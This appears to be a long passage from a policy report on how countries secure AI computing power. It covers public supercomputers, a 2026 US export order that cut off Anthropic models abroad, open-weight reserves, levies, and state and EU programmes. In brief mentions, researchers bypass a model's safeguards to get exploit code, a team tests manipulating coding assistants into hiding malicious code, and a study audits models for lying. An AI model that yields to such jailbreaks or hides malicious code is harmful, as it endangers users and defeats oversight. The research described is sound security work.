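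Running a supercomputer builds expertise that renting computing power doesn't. London Economics found that Isambard-AI and Dawn improved the skills of the people who manage them. People with these skills help a country judge cloud companies' prices and build another supercomputer if it needs one.

Britain is using both public supercomputers and the cloud. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) earmarks up to £250 million for cloud capacity within the AIRR. At £2 an hour, the full amount would buy about three years of Isambard-AI's output. The trade body techUK lists flexible, on-demand capacity among the reasons for adding cloud to the supercomputers. A public machine suits steady work and sensitive data, while the cloud suits short projects and sudden peaks. A government that doesn't yet know how much computing its researchers will use could start with cloud credits and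 build a machine once it has enough regular work to keep one busy.

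## Does national computing power protect a country that loses foreign AI models?

On 12 June 2026, British users lost access to Anthropic's two newest models because the American government had forbidden the company to supply them to foreigners. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer had been fully open for nearly a year, but neither the British government nor any British computer could restore access.

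### From the order to its withdrawal

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that favoured voluntary cooperation. Agencies would design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licences for new models.

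Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

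On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to partners the government had approved. Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners, so some allied cyber defenders had to wait longer for that model than the public did for Fable 5.

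### How export law reached a running model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, which Lutnick gave as his reason for acting, covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

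A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

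The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, compared the result to a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that older models could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time.

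Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government didn't publish its evidence. Foreign users had no part in the argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a fair and transparent process. Such a process might have given allies some warning, though an American statute could still put American security first.

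### How allies reacted

French President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" at the G7 summit that week, according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded with the Americans to share their best models and promised more money for French AI in case they didn't. He also discussed letting allies use the models through trusted partners.

In Britain, the Labour MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's approach of putting safety rules ahead of building AI. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, also reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia.

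Tugendhat's criticism would be stronger if British safety rules had caused the loss, but Britain had no law on frontier developers.

A British law could not have restored the models either. Parliament could have made Anthropic pay a fine for withdrawing them, but Anthropic would have paid it rather than commit a crime in its own country. A contract probably wouldn't have helped, because a supplier can rarely be held liable for obeying its government. Customers who used the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud also lost access.

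More chips alone would not have helped. Isambard-AI needs 53 days to train a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Putting Fable 5 on British machines in advance would have required Anthropic to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable file, and Lutnick's order also covered re-exports and transfers within a country. In such an emergency, a public machine can run a different model if the country already has one.

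### What a country can afford to control

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski used the June interruption to examine how much independence a country without a frontier developer can realistically buy. They assess each layer of AI separately, because a country may control its data and machines without being able to train a leading model. The table gives their rough cost estimate for each layer, along with the layer's likely value in a similar interruption.

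| Layer | What the country would control | Rough cost | Value if foreign models disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | A leading model of its own | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Replaces them, if it keeps up |
| Inference | Machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Replaces part of what they did |
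| Data and governance | Its own data, and the right to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Little by itself |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Useful for those tasks |
| Testing and talent | People who can judge, adapt and run models | Tens of millions a year | Makes a replacement usable |

Cost and scale rule out frontier training for nearly everyone. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs almost $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 newer chips at one site. A single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

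Even a country that spends heavily on AI can remain dependent on foreign technology. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to building frontier models independently.

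They recommend cheaper protections instead. Governments would negotiate access guarantees with the countries that produce frontier models, including published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Important services would use at least two independent suppliers and keep an open-weight model in reserve on domestic machines. Small states would pool their computing power, and all of them would train people and try to keep them from leaving.

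The guarantees are the only part of this mix that could preserve access to the best models, but they are the least reliable part. The American government could break one by citing an emergency, and no court could easily make it reconsider. A guarantee might still help. If Britain's hospitals and cyber agencies had been on an agreed list in June, Lutnick could have exempted them in the first letter, which exempted nobody.

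Pooling computing power works well when members need it at different times, but a worldwide withdrawal of foreign AI models would make them all need it at once. Members would have to agree in advance who gets priority, or buy enough chips for everyone and lose much of the saving.

### The comparison with Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare dependence on American AI with dependence on GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe had been an American ally for decades, but it did not want to depend on an American promise of access.

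The comparison with satellite navigation explains why governments want an alternative to American AI, but it is a poor guide to whether they can build one. A navigation system's task is fairly stable, so Galileo could catch up with GPS and remain useful for years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Galileo's first services began only in December 2016, well over a decade after European governments committed to it, and a country that took as long to build an equivalent of Fable 5 would finish in the late 2030s.

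Galileo also sends its signals without American permission, whereas a European AI data centre needs American-designed chips. The data centre is more like a satellite system whose owner has to buy new satellites from the United States every few years.

As an EU member, Britain helped pay for the Galileo satellite navigation system, but after Brexit it lost access to the encrypted signal for governments. Countries that share a computer or a model therefore need to agree on what happens if one of them leaves.

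### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model is the closest thing to insurance against losing foreign models that a middle power can get now. A government can download the weights, store them and run the model on machines it controls, so nobody abroad can switch that copy off.

Kimi K3 is a demanding example because Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of large clusters at $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost $1.9 million to $3.2 million, though a small cluster would probably cost more per chip. The chips would draw about 100 kilowatts. A service that must never stop needs a second cluster.

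How many people that could serve depends on what they do. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, counting both what the model reads and what it writes:

64 chips × 1,000 tokens × 28,800 seconds = 1.8 billion tokens in an eight-hour day

A ministry with 10,000 staff would have about 184,000 tokens per person each day, or roughly 140,000 words. That is plenty for summarising documents and drafting letters. The health service in England employs about 1.5 million people, so giving them all the same allowance would take 150 such clusters. These would contain 9,600 chips, nearly twice as many as Isambard-AI, and cost $290 million to $480 million. A sensible reserve would cover only urgent hospital work.

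AI agents use far more computing power than office work does. In the hacking test that AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, one attempt could use 100 million tokens. The ministry's 64 chips could complete about 55 tasks of that size a day if they ran nonstop and did nothing else. A reserve that is ample for office work could therefore be much too small to defend a national network.

Many jobs need only a smaller model. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters, and would cost about $240,000 to $400,000 at the same price per chip. Woodward and Rogoyski think much of cyber defence, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models and questioned whether a gap of a few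 percentage points was worth the cost of an all-out race.

The gap is bigger for some work, as AISI and CAISI found in their hacking tests. A defender using Kimi K3 to look for weaknesses would miss routes that an attacker with a better model might find. Kimi K3 came out in July, a month after Lutnick's order, so anyone who needed a replacement in June had to use a weaker model.

A reserve model also needs testing before an emergency. Software that works with Fable 5 may fail with Kimi K3, which responds to instructions differently and, as Moonshot warns, may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests in which important services switch to the reserve. A hospital that first switches models during an emergency could easily do more harm than if it went without AI for a few days.

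### How the option could close

According to CEPA, one attraction of open-source AI is that no country can suddenly ban its use. This is true of a copy that a government already stores on its own machines, but less true of what the government needs to keep that copy useful.

The American government could restrict chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before its main obligations applied, but the government still has the legal powers it used. Under a new cap, existing machines would keep running but would be hard to expand or replace.

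Washington could also limit the use of Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering this, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies defended open models in a joint statement, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If such limits ever apply to American cloud companies, a ministry that rents its backup from one of them could lose it along with the American models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and have enough chips to run them.

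China could stop the supply of new models. According to Compliance Week, Beijing could control the release of weights abroad with few additions to its existing rules. It might do so after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, or because its companies had caught up and no longer gained from giving their models away.

A stored copy would keep working if China stopped publishing models, but it would fall behind newer ones. If the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every five months, a copy that matched the frontier when publication stopped would, a year later, handle tasks only about a fifth as long as those the best models could complete. The country could improve its copy with further training, which takes skilled people and more computing power. A British consortium planned to release an open-weight model trained on Isambard-AI in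 late 2026. It will be weaker than the frontier models, but a future version would not depend on Moonshot's willingness to publish.

### Does a short interruption justify billions?

Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and users could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's. American developers also earn a growing share of their income abroad, so they will press their government to let them keep serving foreign customers. Spending billions on a national alternative therefore looks like an overreaction.

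Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Lutnick lifted the controls, but the Commerce Department "reserves the right" to reimpose the licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The limited release of GPT-5.6 and the later American request to withhold models from AISI also make the events of June look less like an isolated accident. Older American models would not protect a country against a broader order, because the US government can withdraw them too.

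How much protection is worth buying depends on the losses it would prevent. If interruptions happen p times a year, last d days and cost the country c a day, and a reserve prevents a share s of the loss, the reserve is worth p × d × c × s a year. The figures here are invented, except for the 19 days between Lutnick's letter and the return of Fable 5.

| Interruption | How often | Cost per day | Share avoided | Yearly value of the reserve |
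|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | Every 2 years | £5m | Half | £24m |
| 19 days | Every 2 years | £30m | Half | £143m |
| 1 year | Every 20 years | £5m | Half | £46m |

If each day without the models costs £5 million, a reserve for the most important services could be worth having, but insurance alone would not justify a machine like Edinburgh's, which costs £125 million a year. It would if the country came to rely on AI so heavily that each lost day cost £30 million. The short June episode doesn't settle the question, because a rare interruption lasting a year can matter more than several short ones.

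The objection defeats the case for building a British or French equivalent of OpenAI purely as insurance. It is much weaker against Woodward and Rogoyski's proposal, which costs tens or hundreds of millions and is useful in ordinary times. For example, a health service could run its most sensitive work on the reserve machines every day. Woodward and Rogoyski put some cheaper measures first, since most successful attacks still exploit unpatched software and stolen passwords. They think that for a country with little money, a pound spent fixing those weaknesses almost certainly improves security more today than a pound spent training models.

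## Could the law make companies supply the access that public money would buy?

A government that can't afford to buy computing power could try to make companies provide it. The law might require them to serve every customer on equal terms, open their models to researchers, pay into a public fund or set aside part of each new data centre. If regulation can directly replace public spending on computing, it must do so through duties like these. American companies already donate some computing to researchers, which gives an idea of what a government gets without such a law.

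### What companies give voluntarily

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in 2024. It combines time on government and university computers with whatever companies offer. The table gives some of the contributions NSF lists.

| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing |
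| Microsoft (cloud) | $20 million in cloud credits |
| Voltage Park (cloud) | 1 million hours on H100 chips |
| OpenAI (frontier developer) | Up to $1.25 million in access to its models |
| Anthropic (frontier developer) | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |

OpenAI's maximum contribution is about a forty-thousandth of what it has committed to spend on compute for 2026. Voltage Park's million hours would keep a machine the size of Isambard-AI busy for about eight days.

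Even so, the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team in Louisiana that tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into hiding malicious code in normal-looking programs.

The donations came on top of a large public contribution. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the first government and university systems together had the computing power of about 5,000 H100 chips. One government supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5 per cent of that and was due to close in October 2024. AI projects got only part of the machines' time, a total of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

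Companies that donate access decide how much to give, for how long and for which subjects. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines ten programmes that give academics access to AI, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results.

Lavinda also had trouble using an award of 25 accounts for a research team. The university required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting a review, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. A law could require a company to offer more access for longer, but it wouldn't speed up a university's approval.

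The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry's power, describes the pilot as a marketplace of donated resources and doubts that public AI spending can avoid flowing back to industry. Free credits probably win a company future customers by tying researchers to its cloud, as CUDA software ties them to Nvidia's chips.

The programme is becoming permanent, but it will still depend on donors despite the new public money. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) is to receive $35 million over five years to run it, but the grant doesn't pay for infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

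### Who would have to supply it

| Duty | Companies it binds | What users get | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone on equal terms | Chip, cloud and model companies | A right to buy at the usual price | The users |
| Separate cloud and model businesses | Cloud companies that also develop models | A supplier that doesn't compete with them | Shareholders, and customers if costs rise |
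| Give researchers access | Large online services or model developers | Data or use of a model, but no chips | The companies, though researchers pay for their own work |
| Pay a levy | Companies that sell AI in the country | Public compute | Mostly AI customers |
| Reserve part of a data centre | Data-centre owners or their tenants | Computing time | Owners, tenants or landowners |

Most of these duties would fall on companies that Labour's promised law didn't cover. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta are also on Epoch AI's list of frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so a duty to supply it would fall on the companies they rent from. Labour's law would not cover Nvidia, Oracle or most of the cloud business.

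### Equal terms for every customer

A common carrier is a business that must serve anyone who can pay, as railways and telephone companies traditionally had to. Sitaraman and Pascal's utility-style rules would extend this duty to AI, and *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Sitaraman and Narechania, gives more detail. Chip makers would have the duty while chips are scarce, cloud companies would have to publish uniform prices, and model developers could not favour their own applications over other firms'. The rules have to cover prices as well as access, because otherwise a company could shut out a rival by charging it far too much.

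In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) also argues that companies should disclose how much computing they control, who gets it and at what price. A regulator would need that information to tell whether a cloud company was favouring its own business.

These rules would help a start-up that a cloud company refuses to serve because it competes with one of the company's products. They would do much less for a university with no money. A Gateway project can get 10,000 GPU hours free on Isambard-AI. At £2 an hour, those hours would cost £20,000, which the university would still have to pay under equal treatment. Equal treatment also wouldn't increase the supply of chips. A university could order eight on the same terms as a company ordering 100,000, but both might still have to wait.

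The regulator could go further and set a low price for researchers. Sitaraman and Narechania describe how this works for utilities. A company that must serve everyone charges an average price, so customers who are cheap to serve subsidise those who are expensive. But rivals without the same duty can undercut the company and take its profitable customers, so governments have often restricted who may enter such markets. Restricting entry to cloud computing would protect the large companies whose power the rules are supposed to limit.

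Separating cloud businesses from model businesses would be simpler to enforce, because a regulator would only have to check whether a cloud company also sold models, not compare thousands of contracts. Sitaraman and Narechania expect separation to push cloud companies to improve their cloud services instead of expanding into their customers' markets. But it would also break up arrangements that may save money, such as Google designing chips for its own models, and it wouldn't require anyone to give researchers free computing time.

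Equal-terms rules are the easier of the two for a country with foreign suppliers to apply. Amazon and Microsoft have data centres and customers in Britain, so a British regulator could oversee the prices they charge there. In July 2025 an inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended investigating whether both companies' cloud businesses should face special rules. But Britain couldn't realistically split Google in two, and it couldn't make Nvidia send it more chips when buyers everywhere want them. An American export order would also override any British duty to supply.

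### A right of access for researchers

The EU already makes some technology companies share data with outside researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can ask for data that is already public on a service, and those who pass vetting can also ask for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study "systemic risks" to the EU, such as harm to elections or to children.

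The European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules on 31 August 2026 by classifying it as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties start in January 2027, and it is unclear how far they will extend to ordinary conversations that don't search the web. Because classification depends on the number of users, it would not cover a very capable model that few Europeans use.

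Access to internal data has been slow. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One team applied on the day the system opened in October 2025 and learned nearly four months later that it had failed five of the seven tests, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026).

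Accounts differ on whether anyone has obtained vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using it to study Google's AI summaries. Less than two weeks later, in a report on a conference speech by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*) wrote that regulators had approved no applications for such access.

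Even if the system worked well, it would supply evidence about a company's service but not computing power, so it couldn't replace the time that medical and safety researchers get on Isambard-AI.

A law written for AI could require more, such as free use of a model or a view of its inner workings. An American workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), points out that research through paid queries to a model like GPT-4 is limited because the model itself remains unavailable. To measure how much closer access helps, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

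The results depended on the task. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model. For detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real answer, seeing inside the model was decisive. For detecting lies by four language models, seeing one hidden layer mattered most, and extra queries and computing helped modestly.

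A law could therefore sometimes let a company that refuses to open its model pay for extra queries and computing instead. Goyal and colleagues used auditors with at most 200,000 parameters, so the amount needed to make up for the missing access could be very different in a real audit of a frontier model. But their results also suggest that a right of access doesn't make computing unnecessary, since auditors need some of both.

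Legal backing matters most when the research might embarrass a company. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a system for outside research on AI in which model owners could approve or reject every question. Goyal and colleagues describe similar limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

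This kind of duty works fairly well on foreign companies that have many users in the country. The EU's first fine under the Digital Services Act was against X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) explains that researchers outside the EU may also apply for data, but only to study risks to the EU. In 2025, Britain gave itself the power to create a similar scheme, but only for research on online safety. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) says that ministers still have to decide how to govern, fund and design it.

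### A levy on AI revenue

A levy would raise money from companies and let the government choose what computing to buy. Suppose that customers in Britain spend £10 billion a year on AI services and the government takes 1 per cent of the suppliers' revenue:

0.01 × £10 billion = £100 million a year

Suppose that annual sales were £10 billion, an invented figure, and that a levy didn't reduce them. A 1 per cent levy would then raise £100 million a year, four-fifths of the £125 million a year that Edinburgh's supercomputer costs before staff and electricity. A rate of 1.25 per cent would cover all of it. At £2 an hour, £100 million could instead rent 50 million GPU hours, slightly more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. A rate of 3 per cent would match the £300 million that DSIT expects to invest in the AIRR in 2029.

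American telephone companies have paid a levy like this for decades. The Universal Service Fund uses it to subsidise phone and internet connections for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Companies contribute a share of what customers pay them for interstate and international calls, and usually add the cost to customers' bills. The rate rose from under 6 per cent in 2000 to more than 30 per cent in 2024, largely because customers moved to services that the levy didn't cover.

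An AI levy could lose revenue in the same way. Companies sell AI inside search engines, office software and phones, and could attribute little of the price to AI. The levy should also apply only to final sales, as the American one does. Otherwise the government would tax the same money twice, once when OpenAI pays a cloud company and again when a customer pays OpenAI. A developer that gives its model away, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, would owe nothing on those copies, but the levy could still cover cloud companies that charge customers to run them.

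Customers would probably pay much of a levy on AI companies. When Britain introduced a 2 per cent tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces in 2020, Google added 2 per cent to the price of adverts shown in Britain. If AI companies passed on the whole of a £100 million levy and public bodies bought a fifth of the country's AI services, public budgets would pay £20 million of it.

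That tax also showed that Britain can collect money from American technology companies, because it applied to their British business wherever they were based. But such taxes are politically difficult. Canada withdrew its own digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy small enough for future American presidents to ignore may raise too little to buy much access.

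A levy replaces the general taxpayer as the source of money for public compute. The government still has to choose a machine, build it and decide who uses it, so the levy isn't a substitute for public compute. For a treasury with a large deficit, the new source of money may matter more than a substitute would, but the money would arrive gradually. At £100 million a year, saving the £750 million price of Edinburgh's machine would take seven and a half years.

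### Computing time from new data centres

Goodman suggests requiring companies that build data centres to set aside "civic compute credits" for charities, local governments and schools, much as a property developer might have to provide a public park. American cable companies needed local permission to lay their cables, and they had to reserve channels for public, educational and government use when they built their networks.

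A small share of new capacity could supply a lot of computing. DSIT's target for 2030 implies about 4 gigawatts of new AI data centres in Britain, 1 per cent of which is 40 megawatts. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, that would power 22,000 to 31,000 chips, or four to nearly six times as many as Isambard-AI has, and the chips would cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion.

Where land with a power connection is scarce, the builder may pass that cost to the landowner by offering less for the site. Elsewhere, the builder will charge tenants more or build in another country. Governments have the most room to bargain where companies are queuing for electricity, because an earlier connection may be worth more to a company than 1 per cent of its chips. They could offer faster connections in return for computing, though other customers in the queue would wait longer.

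Under English planning law, a council can ask a housebuilder for affordable homes, but such obligations must be necessary to make the development acceptable and directly related to it. Requiring a data centre to provide free computing for a university 200 miles away would probably fail that test, so Parliament would have to change the law. It would also have to decide whom to bind, because many data-centre owners rent out space and power while their tenants own the chips. The condition should require a share of whatever capacity the site has at the time, because a fixed set of chips would become obsolete within a few years.

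Foreign ownership is less of a problem here than with the other duties. The building can't be moved abroad, and an American company that wants planning permission in Britain has to meet British conditions. But the company could control the software and staff that keep the reserved chips running, so the government would need its own operators and a right to take over if the company withdrew. A country where nobody is building data centres would get nothing from such a rule and would have to rely on a levy, which it could collect no matter where the AI runs.

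## How have other governments combined regulation and public computing?

In November 2026 Californian officials proposed a small levy of this kind. AI developers would pay a surcharge on the fees they are charged for independent safety checks, and the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state had written into law a year earlier but never funded. California, New York, the European Union and South Korea have both binding rules on frontier developers and a public computing programme, though California's computing programme is still only a plan. Canada, India, Japan and the Gulf states have paid for computing without comparable rules. There is no clear case of a government choosing regulation instead of public computing and keeping to that choice.

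### California puts both in one law

Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills and included CalCompute, a public computing cluster, in each. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have required the state to form a consortium to plan CalCompute. Under the bill, the safety duties were meant to avoid the most severe risks, while CalCompute was meant to give academic researchers and start-ups access to compute.

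Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to rules based on a model's size and cost, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He didn't mention CalCompute, the bill's public computing plan. But a Californian governor can veto individual items only where a bill spends money, so vetoing the safety rules meant vetoing the computing plan too.

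In CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, a campaign group, urged legislators to save CalCompute. Wiener brought the cluster back in January 2025 in a new bill, SB 53. CalCompute had been a minor part of SB 1047, a safety bill, but the March draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contained only CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature added the duties on developers later, drawing on a report that Newsom's expert group published in June. Newsom signed the new bill exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

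SB 53's duties on developers took effect in January 2026, but CalCompute has not started. The section on CalCompute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, becomes operative "only upon an appropriation", and SB 53 appropriated no money. SB 1047 had the same condition, so it would not have funded CalCompute either if Newsom had signed it in 2024.

In May 2026 California left CalCompute out of its budget, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The law calls for a consortium of 14 appointed members, including academics, trade unionists and technical experts, but that part of the law has no force without the money. An independent group that had been working with the state's Government Operations Agency therefore formed its own consortium, with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven Californian universities. It plans to meet the law's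 deadline of 1 January 2027 for reporting on what computing the state already has and who still needs it.

Meanwhile, in June the state agreed to a contract that gives its agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. This may help civil servants, but it doesn't help a university team that needs to train a model.

### A surcharge on safety checks

The Government Operations Agency proposed the surcharge on 16 November, in a report on AI safety laws. According to StateScoop, the public would own and operate CalCompute, and independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. This ties the two policies together more closely than either of Wiener's bills did, because regulation would fund the computing used to help check the companies.

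The surcharge depends on another proposal in the same report. A law that Newsom signed in September 2026 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to check AI models, and the report would require developers to use such checks throughout training and deployment. If the checks stayed voluntary, a surcharge would make them more expensive and discourage some developers from using them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office's announcement of the report, gave as headline measures baseline standards, the mandatory checks, an emergency power to shut models down, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors, but did not include CalCompute among them.

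Even with mandatory checks, the surcharge might raise little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers pay $100 million a year for the checks and the surcharge is 10 per cent. CalCompute would get $10 million. At $2.50 per GPU hour, that would rent 4 million hours, about a twelfth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. This could support a useful testing programme, since testing needs much less compute than research, but it wouldn't be enough for the state's universities. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports the proposal but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what communities need.

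Newsom leaves office in January 2027, days after the consortium's report is due. His successor and the legislature will decide whether CalCompute gets any money.

### New York builds the machine first

In January 2024, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI, a computing centre shared by the state's universities. Under the original $400 million plan, the state would provide up to $275 million, and universities and private donors would provide the rest. Later funding took the total above $500 million. Researchers began using the first machine, in Buffalo, in late 2024, about a year before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

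New York funded its public computer, Empire AI, through the budget and passed its law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, separately, so a dispute over one couldn't hold up the other. It had a working computer before it had the law. California put its planned public computer, CalCompute, in the same bills as its rules for developers. Newsom's veto of the first bill, SB 1047, therefore delayed CalCompute by a year. He signed the second, SB 53, which gave CalCompute an official plan and a deadline but no money. Supporters have used the plan and deadline to keep the project going, while New York had a computer running during the same two years.

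### The European Union does both at once

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. Four days later its member states changed the rules of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for Europe, so that it could set up "AI factories". These centres give start-ups, small firms and researchers time on a supercomputer and help in using it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 of them. Thirteen "antennas" connect places without an AI factory, such as Ireland, Malta and Britain, to one elsewhere.

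The largest EuroHPC machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, which uses the same chips. It was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

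The planned gigafactories are much larger. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to bid for up to seven, rather than the four or five in earlier plans. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. If all seven are built, they will have at least 600,000 chips, or 110 times as many as Isambard-AI.

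The announced cost is €30 billion, but little of that is certain. DW (2026) reports that the EU and its member states are to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. According to Open Future, a European digital policy group, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Those two sums make up about 7 per cent of the total. More EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

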